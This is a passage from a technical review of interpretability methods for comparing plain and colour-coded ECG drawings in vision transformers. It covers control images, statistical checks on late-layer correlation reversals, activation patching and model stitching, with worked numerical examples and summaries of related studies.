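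Alahmadi and colleagues asked 43 people with no training in reading ECGs to judge 40 recordings, with and without colour. Colour raised the average AUC from 0.895 to 0.935. But every drawing, including the plain ones, had a dashed line at the risk threshold for that heart rate. According to the thesis, viewers without colour seemed to look mainly at the gap between the T wave and this line. People and networks can't be compared directly on these figures, but adding the same line to the plain images would show how well a network does when it has the threshold without the colour.

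### What happens with arbitrary colours?

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two controls that they didn't run. The first is a plain trace copied into all three colour channels, which should perform like the standard plain trace. This would test very little, since a black line on white already has the same values in all three channels. The second is an arbitrary colour map with no clinical design. Because colour makes the image more like the photographs the network was trained on, they expect this map to give some, but not all, of the benefit.

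"Arbitrary" could mean several things. If a researcher swaps the colours but keeps the bands in the same positions, so that green marks the threshold instead of dark orange, the image still shows where the threshold is. A trained network or probe could learn the new code and do just as well, but that wouldn't show that the clinical information is unimportant. The researcher would remove that information only by making the bands stop following the heart rate.

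Work on other signals shows why the choice of colours needs testing. A spectrogram has one value per pixel, which software often turns into a colour. The review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) points out that the colours depend on the program and even its version, and finds no logical justification for using them as input to a network. It adds that networks can learn to handle any such scale. This applies to networks in training, but a frozen model can't adapt to an unfamiliar palette.

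Even trained networks can be sensitive to the colour map. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), classifiers trained on spectrograms in one colour scheme were less accurate than those trained on the same kind of spectrogram in the standard scheme. *Wavelet Selection and Employment for Side-Channel Disassembly* (2021) provides a better control by comparing 176 colour maps on images of signals given off by a running processor, with two training runs for each map. A study of encodings could repeat its layer profile with a few dozen colour maps and show the spread. WorldStream used one colour map throughout, which makes its encodings comparable but leaves open whether their order would change with another map.

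Wrong colours can also reduce accuracy more than removing colour does. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) tested convolutional networks on objects in their usual colours, in grey and in unusual colours. Accuracy was highest for the usual colours and lowest for the unusual ones. Heartbeats have no usual colour, so the result may not carry over. But if an arbitrary palette performs worse than a plain trace, the palette may be interfering with the model. Better results with the original colours then wouldn't prove that their clinical meaning helped.

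Removing colour can also have side effects. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* reports that turning images grey made probes worse at identifying the kind of object as well as its colour. A difference between a coloured drawing and its grey copy could therefore reflect a general difficulty with grey images.

### Drawings that would separate the causes

Filling the area under a heartbeat changes the drawing's brightness and adds edges, even without colour. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute all the differences between their two drawings to colour, but a plain grey fill might produce some of them. The original colours end 80 milliseconds after the risk threshold, so the edge of a grey fill that ends at the same point could reveal the threshold. The grey fill should instead end a fixed time after the spike in every beat.

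The following set of drawings would separate most of the possible causes.

| Compare | With | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trace | Grey fill that ends at a fixed time | Effect of filling the area |
| Grey fill | Colour bands at fixed times | Effect of colour, including its use as a ruler for time |
| Bands at fixed times | Original colours | Effect of adjusting the bands to heart rate |
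| Original colours | Bands placed using another beat's heart rate | Effect of the correct threshold, with similar colours overall |
| Original colours | Same bands with the palette shuffled | Effect of the particular colours and their order |
| Plain trace | Plain trace with a line at the threshold | Effect of the threshold without fill or colour |

In the one-model design, some of these comparisons can be added together at each layer. Write p for the model's vector for the plain trace, g for the grey fill, t for colour bands at fixed times and c for the original colours. Then

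c − p = (g − p) + (t − g) + (c − t)

This divides the total difference exactly into the effects of filling, colour and adjustment to heart rate. Suppose that at the last layer, after the final normalisation, these effects are (5, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (6, 1). If each is projected onto the total difference, filling accounts for 81% of its length, colour for 16% and heart rate for 3%. But if the output layer calculates risk from the second coordinate alone, the adjustment to heart rate causes the entire change in the prediction.

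Each property's share of the effect depends on the order in which the researcher adds the properties, because the network isn't linear. Adjusting the bands to heart rate might have a large effect when the bands are coloured and almost none when they are shades of grey. Drawing a grey version with the adjusted bands would show whether the adjustment works by itself or only with colour.

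## Is a reversal in the last layers a real re-ranking of evidence or an artifact?

A model may treat plain and coloured drawings of the same heartbeats alike through most of its layers, then show a reversed layer profile near the output. The reversal may mean that different heartbeats, or different parts of a heartbeat, now count most towards the model's answer. But one odd heartbeat, an offset between the encodings, or the pretraining task can produce the same curve. Nobody appears to have tested such a reversal for two encodings of one signal in a frozen vision transformer, so the tests below come from related work.

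### Three kinds of inversion

"Late-layer inversion" can refer to any of three patterns, which have different meanings.

| What happens in the last layers | What it would mean if real |
|---|---|
| A correlation between the encodings turns negative | Items that score high under one encoding score low under the other |
| A similarity profile turns back, for example by falling and then rising | Late blocks undo a difference that earlier blocks produced |
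| One encoding's probe accuracy overtakes the other's | Late blocks make a property easier to read linearly under one encoding, or harder under the other |

Only a negative correlation directly concerns ranking, and only if the researcher correlated scores for items, such as the predicted risk of each heartbeat or the importance of each image region. A negative correlation between the 768 entries of two vectors does not show which heartbeat ranks highest.

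A profile can turn back without any change in ranking. It can also turn back when the output has changed greatly. In the SteerViT experiment, SigLIP's vectors moved back towards the originals in the final blocks, although the text prompt had changed the result.

Probe accuracies that cross between layers are the weakest sign of re-ranking. Suppose a probe for the QT interval is more accurate on plain drawings up to layer 9 and more accurate on coloured ones from layer 10. The model may still use the interval for both kinds of drawing or for neither.

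### One item can reverse a correlation

Suppose ten items score 1, 2, …, 10 under encoding A. Under encoding B, the first nine keep their scores, but the tenth scores −30.

The mean is 5.5 under A and 1.5 under B. The products of the items' deviations from these means add up to −97.5, and the squared deviations add up to 82.5 and 1,162.5, so

Pearson correlation = −97.5 / √(82.5 × 1,162.5) = −0.31

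For the Spearman correlation, the tenth item drops from the highest rank to the lowest, and each of the other nine moves up by one. The squared rank changes add up to 81 + 9 = 90, so

Spearman correlation = 1 − (6 × 90) / (10 × 99) = 0.45

Without the tenth item, both correlations are 1. A single item has produced an apparent inversion while the other nine kept their order exactly.

The Pearson correlation turns negative when the tenth score falls below about −8.3, but it can't fall below −0.52 however low that score goes. For n evenly spaced items the limit is −√(3/(n + 1)), which is only −0.05 for 1,000 items, so one low score can pull the correlation less far below zero in a larger sample. This limit no longer holds if the item is extreme under both encodings. With a tenth score of 100 under A and −100 under B, the Pearson correlation of the ten items is −0.99, while the Spearman correlation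 is still 0.45.

The tenth item may be worth inspecting because the model treats it differently. It could be a beat recorded with a loose electrode, or one whose colour bands are in the wrong place. But many items would have to change places, not just one, to support a claim that the model ranks evidence differently.

### Other causes that involve no re-ranking

A chance correlation can look like strong evidence when many heartbeats come from few people. Suppose the correlation across 990 heartbeats is −0.30 at the last layer. If the beats were independent and the true correlation were zero, the typical random error would be 1/√989, or about 0.03, so −0.30 would be very strong evidence of a real correlation. But if the beats come from 22 people and each person's beats are nearly identical, there are effectively only 22 independent points. The typical error is then 1/√21, or about 0.22, and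 a correlation of −0.30 could easily arise by chance.

Testing many layers makes a chance reversal more likely. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Layers aren't independent, because the running sum carries each layer's values into the next, so the true probability is lower. But for the same reason, noise at layer 10 will probably appear at layers 11 and 12 too, so a chance reversal can look like a steady trend.

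One remedy is to shuffle the pairing many times, keeping each person's data together, and record the lowest correlation across all layers in each shuffle. The observed minimum should be lower than at least 95% of the shuffled minimums. Choosing the layer and the score before looking at the results would serve the same purpose.

An offset alone can make an uncentred cosine negative, so an offset that grows with depth can look like an inversion. Let the part of a vector that is specific to a heartbeat have length 1 and be identical under both encodings. Add an offset of length m at right angles to it under A, and subtract the same offset under B. The cosine is then

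(1 − m²) / (1 + m²)

If m grows from 0.5 to 2 over the last layers, the cosine falls from 0.6 to −0.6, although the arrangement of the heartbeats hasn't changed.

The final normalisation, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a block, rescales each vector and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number. Suppose the last block produces the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) for the two drawings, which have a cosine of 0.98. If the learned numbers are 0.01 and 1, and we ignore the rest of the step, the vectors become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98. The entries that disagree may have done so for many layers while a large entry shared by both drawings kept the cosine high. In that case the disagreement is real and may well matter to the output, but it didn't begin in the last layer.

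A study can avoid this confusion by applying the final normalisation to every layer's vectors before scoring them, or by showing results with and without it. Working before or after this step can affect the results. In *FLIP* (2026), interventions on a vision-language model produced their full pattern of effects only when applied after the final normalisation. The same interventions on raw layer outputs, including those of layer 32, reproduced the pattern only in part.

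### What pretraining does to the last layers

The last layers of a pretrained model are often specialised for its training task, and some tasks produce a reversal by themselves. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compared each transformer layer of several speech models with the features that enter the first layer, using about 180,000 short slices of sound from 500 recordings. It measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the entries in two tables that correlate as strongly as possible.

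In models trained to recover their own input features, such as wav2vec 2.0, the first layers were similar to the input, the middle layers less so, and the last layers similar again. This final rise was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, which were trained to predict features from one of their middle layers. In Whisper, which was trained on written transcripts, the similarity kept falling to the last layer.

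Comparing two related models suggests that the training task causes the turn. FaST-VGS learned to match speech with pictures, and its similarity to the input fell throughout. FaST-VGS+ had the same objective, but its last four layers were also trained on a task like wav2vec 2.0's, and its similarity rose again at the end. In networks with random weights, the representations changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the turn.

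These comparisons are between a layer and the input within one model, but they suggest how a similar reversal could appear between two encodings. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of images might discard much of the colour information in its middle layers, then represent it again near the end to reconstruct pixels. The representations of plain and coloured drawings would then grow more alike in the middle layers and less alike near the end, even if the same part of the heartbeat mattered throughout.

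Probe accuracy can reverse for the same reason. In the speech models that reconstruct their input, information about which speech sound is being spoken peaked in a middle layer and dropped sharply in the highest ones.

A heartbeat model shows a similar pattern. In *ECG-Soup*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a twelve-layer transformer on about 400,000 ECG recordings, hiding 75% of the patches and having the model reconstruct them. The model is a one-dimensional vision transformer, so its patches are stretches of the signal itself rather than pieces of a drawing. They then froze the model and trained probes on each layer to classify heart conditions. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined in the last ones, as did the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a recording.

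Nguyen and colleagues explain the rise by the averaging in attention. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two tokens in a layer. If each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens, then

Δ after the step ≤ (1 − c) × Δ before the step

where c is the smallest overlap between any two tokens' attention weights. Repeated averaging therefore draws the tokens together. In the last layers, they argue, the reconstruction task pushes the tokens apart again, because each one needs details of its own stretch of signal.

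The inequality holds for the averaging alone. A real block also transforms the values, adds the result to the running sum and applies a feed-forward step, any of which can increase the distances. There is also no comparison with a second model that has the same design but a different task. Pasad's comparison across training tasks is therefore better evidence that the objective causes late reversals, although the ECG result is consistent with that explanation.

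A researcher who finds a reversal in the last layers of one model should repeat the layer-by-layer comparison in several models with different pretraining. If the reversal appears only in models pretrained by reconstruction, the pretraining objective is the more likely explanation.

### Is the reversal stable?

The easiest test is to replace Pearson correlation with Spearman rank correlation and then resample by source. For heartbeats, this means drawing people at random with replacement, keeping all the beats of each person drawn, and recomputing the correlation at every layer. The test should produce a confidence interval for the change in correlation between layers as well as for the correlation at the last layer, because a reversal is a change between layers.

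Hutchinson and colleagues resampled this way for their explanation scores, with 5,000 draws. Their risky beats from the first visit came from only 17 people, and resampling people instead of beats made the intervals for faithfulness considerably wider. To compare how well the plain and coloured networks detected risk, they rescored both on every draw, which gives an interval for the difference between the two scores.

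People who appear more than once in the data don't cause the problem here that they cause for CKA, because a correlation of item scores doesn't compare pairs of items. RSA does compare pairs, so leaving out one person at a time is safer there.

Reversals in the ranking of visual evidence can pass this kind of test. *Conditional Visual Evidence Utility* (2026) examines cases where the more useful of two pieces of visual evidence changes with what other evidence the model already has. In frozen OpenCLIP and SigLIP encoders, it reports robust reversals in 68% to 77% of positive cases and 1% to 9% of negative ones, with intervals from resampling whole scenes.

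The measurement method still affected the reversal rate in the negative cases, which was about 1% when the researchers added up separate scores for each piece of evidence and about 9% when they drew the pieces together in one image. These reversals occur between states of evidence, not between layers or encodings, but they show why a study needs cases where no reversal should occur.

The researcher should next centre each encoding separately, to remove any inversion caused by an offset, and repeat the comparison with random weights. If the profile is flat in the untrained networks, the training objective could still be the cause of the reversal, as in the speech models.

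Even the comparison between pretrained and random weights can reverse with the choice of scale. On the image benchmark MPI3D-realistic, Kutluozen and colleagues measured how much of a representation's variance is explained by known properties of the image. The highest possible score was 0.96 for random weights and 0.35 for pretrained ones. As a share of that maximum, the pretrained model scored 0.53 and the random one 0.42. Multiplying each share by its maximum gives raw scores of roughly 0.19 for the pretrained model and 0.40 for the random one, which reverses the order. A reversal that appears only after such a rescaling is weak support for a claim about evidence.

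### Does the reversal reach the output?

Output projection tests whether an inversion lies in a direction that matters to the model's answer. For a decision between risky and safe, with output weights w₁ and w₂, the score of a heartbeat at layer l is

s_l = (w₁ − w₂) · LN(x_l)

where x_l is the class token and LN is the final normalisation. The difference between the weights is the right direction because adding the same amount to both categories' scores leaves the decision unchanged. The researcher computes s_l for every heartbeat under both encodings and takes the Spearman correlation at each layer.

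For example, four heartbeats could have the vectors (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) under encoding A, with the first entry of each vector as the output score.

| Change under encoding B | Cosine for every heartbeat | Linear CKA | Order of the output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second entry changes sign | −0.8 | 1 | Same |
| The first entry changes sign | 0.8 | 1 | Reversed |

The ranking is unchanged in the case with the strongly negative cosine and completely reversed in the case with the strongly positive one. Neither cosine nor CKA can replace the projection.

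At the last layer, the projection gives the model's score, apart from a constant. If the two encodings put the heartbeats in the same order there, no re-ranking of heartbeats has reached the output, regardless of the similarity profile. The model could still rely on different regions of the image to produce that order.

At earlier layers the projection is a rough guide, because training never fitted the output weights to those layers' vectors. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language models. It uses the language model's output layer to rank words for each image token, and follows the ranks of relevant words through the layers. Using ranks avoids comparing raw scores, whose scale changes with depth. In these models the image tokens come before the question, so their vectors depend only on the image. A high rank therefore shows what information a token contains,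 but can't show that the answer depends on that information.

A frozen model trained on photographs has no category for heartbeat risk, so the researcher must use the weights of a trained probe as the output direction. Any conclusion then applies to the model and probe together. The researcher should train one probe on both encodings, because separate probes would define two output directions.

### Swapping internal states between the two runs

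Projection shows that a difference points towards the output, but only an intervention can show that it changes the answer. In activation patching, the researcher runs both drawings through the model, copies some of the vectors from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient) at a chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers continue. With s for the output score,

recovery = (s_patched − s_recipient) / (s_donor − s_recipient)

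A recovery of 1 means that the patch produced the donor's score, and 0 means that it had no effect. Recovery is above 1 if the patch overshoots the donor's score and below 0 if it pushes the score the other way. If the two drawings had almost the same score before patching, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless, so these pairs have to be left out.

Copying all 197 vectors at any layer gives a recovery of 1 because the later blocks receive no other input. In a standard vision transformer, copying the class token after the last block also gives 1, and copying the patch tokens there gives 0. The architecture fixes these values, so they don't measure evidence. In vision-language models, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0 from patching the image encoder's whole output,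 but weak effects spread over many heads from patching its attention heads one at a time. A low recovery for each part therefore doesn't show that the parts together are unimportant.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched a vision transformer layer by layer. They fine-tuned a twelve-layer base-size model to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then paired images that differed in one shape, such as an image with two shapes and a copy with one removed, and swapped tokens between them in both directions.

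Copying the token of the extra shape changed the count from 1 to 2 only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token of a shape that was present in both images changed the count, so that token had acquired information about the rest of the image. Copying the class token changed the count only in the final layers.

The linear probe results differed from the patching results. Probes on the class token predicted the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before patching that token had any effect. Probes on the shapes' tokens reached 90% only in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang report that the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The task is artificial and the model was fine-tuned, but the result is directly relevant to crossings in probe accuracy. If the plain drawing's patch tokens overtake the coloured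 drawing's in probe accuracy in the last layers, the model may no longer be using those tokens.

Patching can also show how long an image region keeps controlling the answer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) paired images with copies that lacked a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly affected the output. In fine-tuned base-size vision transformers and ResNet-50s, they replaced only the vectors at the cue's position and measured the recovery at each layer.

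They also measured what share of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's position. In the vision transformers, this share declined before the recovery did in 83% to 89% of cases. The recovery then fell and stayed low from a median depth of 57% on the bird images and 62% on a set of car images. The cue still affected the answer after that point, but its influence had spread to other tokens.

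For a heartbeat drawing, replacing the T-wave patches at layer 11 may not change the output even if the model relies heavily on the T wave. A researcher who wants to know which part of the beat matters most should replace each region's patches in the early layers and rank the regions by how much the output changes. To investigate a late inversion, the researcher should replace the class token or what a late block adds to it.

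### A worked patching case

In a hypothetical case, the correlation between the encodings turns negative at block 11. For one risky heartbeat, the output score is −1.0 for the plain drawing and 3.0 for the coloured one. The researcher keeps the class token that enters block 11 but replaces what the block adds to it with what the block added in another run. Block 12 and the output layer then operate as usual.

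| Recipient | Donor | Score after the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run | Coloured run of the same heartbeat | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Coloured run | Plain run of the same heartbeat | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Plain run | Coloured runs of unrelated safe heartbeats (average) | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Plain run | Coloured runs of unrelated risky heartbeats (average) | 1.2 | 0.55 |

The recovery in the last two rows uses the same gap of 4.0 between the heartbeat's own two drawings. In the first two rows, adding block 11's contribution to the plain run raises the predicted risk, and removing it from the coloured run lowers the risk. The safe donors are also coloured but have almost no effect, so the block isn't just responding to the presence of colour. The risky donors work nearly as well as the heartbeat's own coloured run, which suggests that the block adds a signal of risk common to many beats rather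 than details of this one.

If the safe donors had also raised the score to 1.4, the block would be adding about the same amount to every coloured drawing. That could push many beats over the decision threshold without changing their order.

The results in the table concern only one heartbeat. To test for re-ranking, the researcher would patch every heartbeat's plain run and rank the beats by their new scores. If block 11 causes the ranking to differ under colour, the new order should be closer to the coloured order than the original plain order was.

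Several recent studies show why the direction of patching and the choice of donor matter. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches vision-language models in both directions between two prompts about the same image, one asking what is visible and the other asking what is usual. It counts how often the answer flips, for example from red to blue for a picture of a blue strawberry. A flip rate is easier to interpret than a recovery score, but it misses changes too small to flip the answer.

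In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), patches between pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one could push nine models away from the visible answer but never towards it. The paper interprets this as a causal effect in one direction. Such a result needs more caution when comparing encodings, because a patch that only disrupts the computation could also spoil a correct answer but could not produce one. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also identifies controls and donor selection as recurring concerns in patching work. For heartbeats, a donor from the same encoding, such as another person's plain drawing, would show how much effect disruption alone has.

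### When the encodings have separate networks

Patching assumes both runs use the same coordinates, which two separately trained networks may not. Model stitching deals with this by passing the output of the first l layers of one network (the sender) through a simple map T and into the later layers of the other (the receiver). T is usually a matrix plus a constant vector, applied to every token, and both networks stay frozen. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, the two representations count as functionally similar at that layer.

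The result depends heavily on how the researcher fits T. Task loss matching trains T so that the combined network classifies correctly, while direct matching fits T to bring the sender's vectors as close as possible to the receiver's. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two methods on ten small vision transformers and ten ResNet-18 networks. They tested whether each layer of a network was most similar to itself. Direct matching and CKA always passed, but task loss matching passed for only 24% of layers in the vision transformers and 64% in the ResNets.

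Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failure to vectors that are unlike the receiver's normal inputs but still lead it to the right category. A good score from task loss matching can therefore come from the flexibility of T.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one convolutional network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then assigned each colour a digit and trained a stitch from the first network to the second, using only the colour patches. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on images that contained no digits, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Clusters of random noise also worked in place of the colour network. With coloured drawings, a network that detects warm colours and one that measures the T wave could be just as easy to stitch together, so a successful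 stitch wouldn't show that they use the same evidence.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such results to ordinary stitching's failure to test which differences between inputs each network ignores. It proposes testing compatibility both forwards and backwards, and comparing predictions item by item instead of overall accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that training a stitch on the task estimates how much usable information about the label the receiver's representation has that the sender's lacks. This amount can be small in one direction and large in the other, which is another reason to stitch in both.

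Two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model may not need a trained map to connect them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) connected fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT directly. All the copies did about equally well at the task they were trained for, judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a harder test showed that some used sentence structure while others relied on shared words.

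Direct stitching barely reduced accuracy in the early layers. When the switch came after more than 75% of the depth, accuracy dropped significantly for networks stitched across the two groups but hardly at all for networks stitched within a group. CKA also showed the difference in the late layers. This is good evidence that a late divergence can accompany a real difference in the evidence networks use, at least in fine-tuned language models. The comparison within each group makes it convincing because it shows that ordinary variation in training doesn't produce the same drop.

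### Which results favour re-ranking?

| Test | Favours re-ranking | Favours an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of item scores | Still negative | Positive again |
| Resampling people | The change keeps its sign | The change depends on one or two people |
| Lowest score over all layers in shuffled data | The observed minimum is lower than nearly all of them | Shuffles often go as low |
| Centring each encoding separately | The inversion remains | The inversion disappears |
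| Random weights | No inversion | The same inversion |
| Models with other training objectives | The inversion appears in several | It appears only after training to reconstruct |
| Projection onto the output direction | The order of the items changes | The order stays the same |
| Patching in both directions | Each patch moves the score towards the donor's | No effect, or an effect in one direction only |
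| Patches from unrelated signals | Effect depends on the donor's risk | Any donor from that encoding has the same effect |

The tests in the first six rows can identify a false inversion with little effort, but passing them all wouldn't show that the model uses the difference. A claim of re-ranking needs the last three, which concern the output. A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have patched the wrong tokens or chosen a layer where the information had already spread.

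No study comparing plain and coloured heartbeats has reported a late-layer inversion, because none compared layers. Hutchinson and colleagues report reversals in their explanation scores, and the table's logic applies to those. The faithfulness of occlusion was positive with colour and negative without, but much of the gap behind this apparent inversion came from the two networks' different predictions. Even within the coloured network, the median for guided backpropagation was 0.698 on the risky beats the network detected and −0.092 on those it missed.

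In the opposite reversal, colour did worse for three methods on the beats that both networks had classified correctly, but this result is based on only 20 beats from at most 17 people. Neither reversal is good evidence that the networks rank parts of the heartbeat differently.

A smaller reversal in the same study looks like noise. At the first visit, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, concentrated more on the QT region in plain drawings than in coloured ones (0.825 against 0.736). At the follow-up visit the order was reversed (0.778 against 0.792), but the difference wasn't significant. The method's maps also changed almost completely under small changes to the image. Its stability score was at most 0.010, while most other methods scored above 0.5.

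Alahmadi and Hasan come closest to claiming a re-ranking. They report that without colour, their network focused on irrelevant features of the ECG as well as the T wave, and that colour helped it pick out the T wave's shape and duration. They based this on example images from a single explanation method. They gave no ranking that could be resampled and did not intervene on the network.

The frozen BiomedCLIP model that Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi used would allow a proper test. The same network processes both drawings, so its states can be swapped directly between them, and a probe trained on both could supply the output direction. They analysed only the final image vector, where coloured drawings gave better results in every trained configuration. Their results therefore contain no reversal to explain, and it is unknown whether one occurs at an earlier layer.
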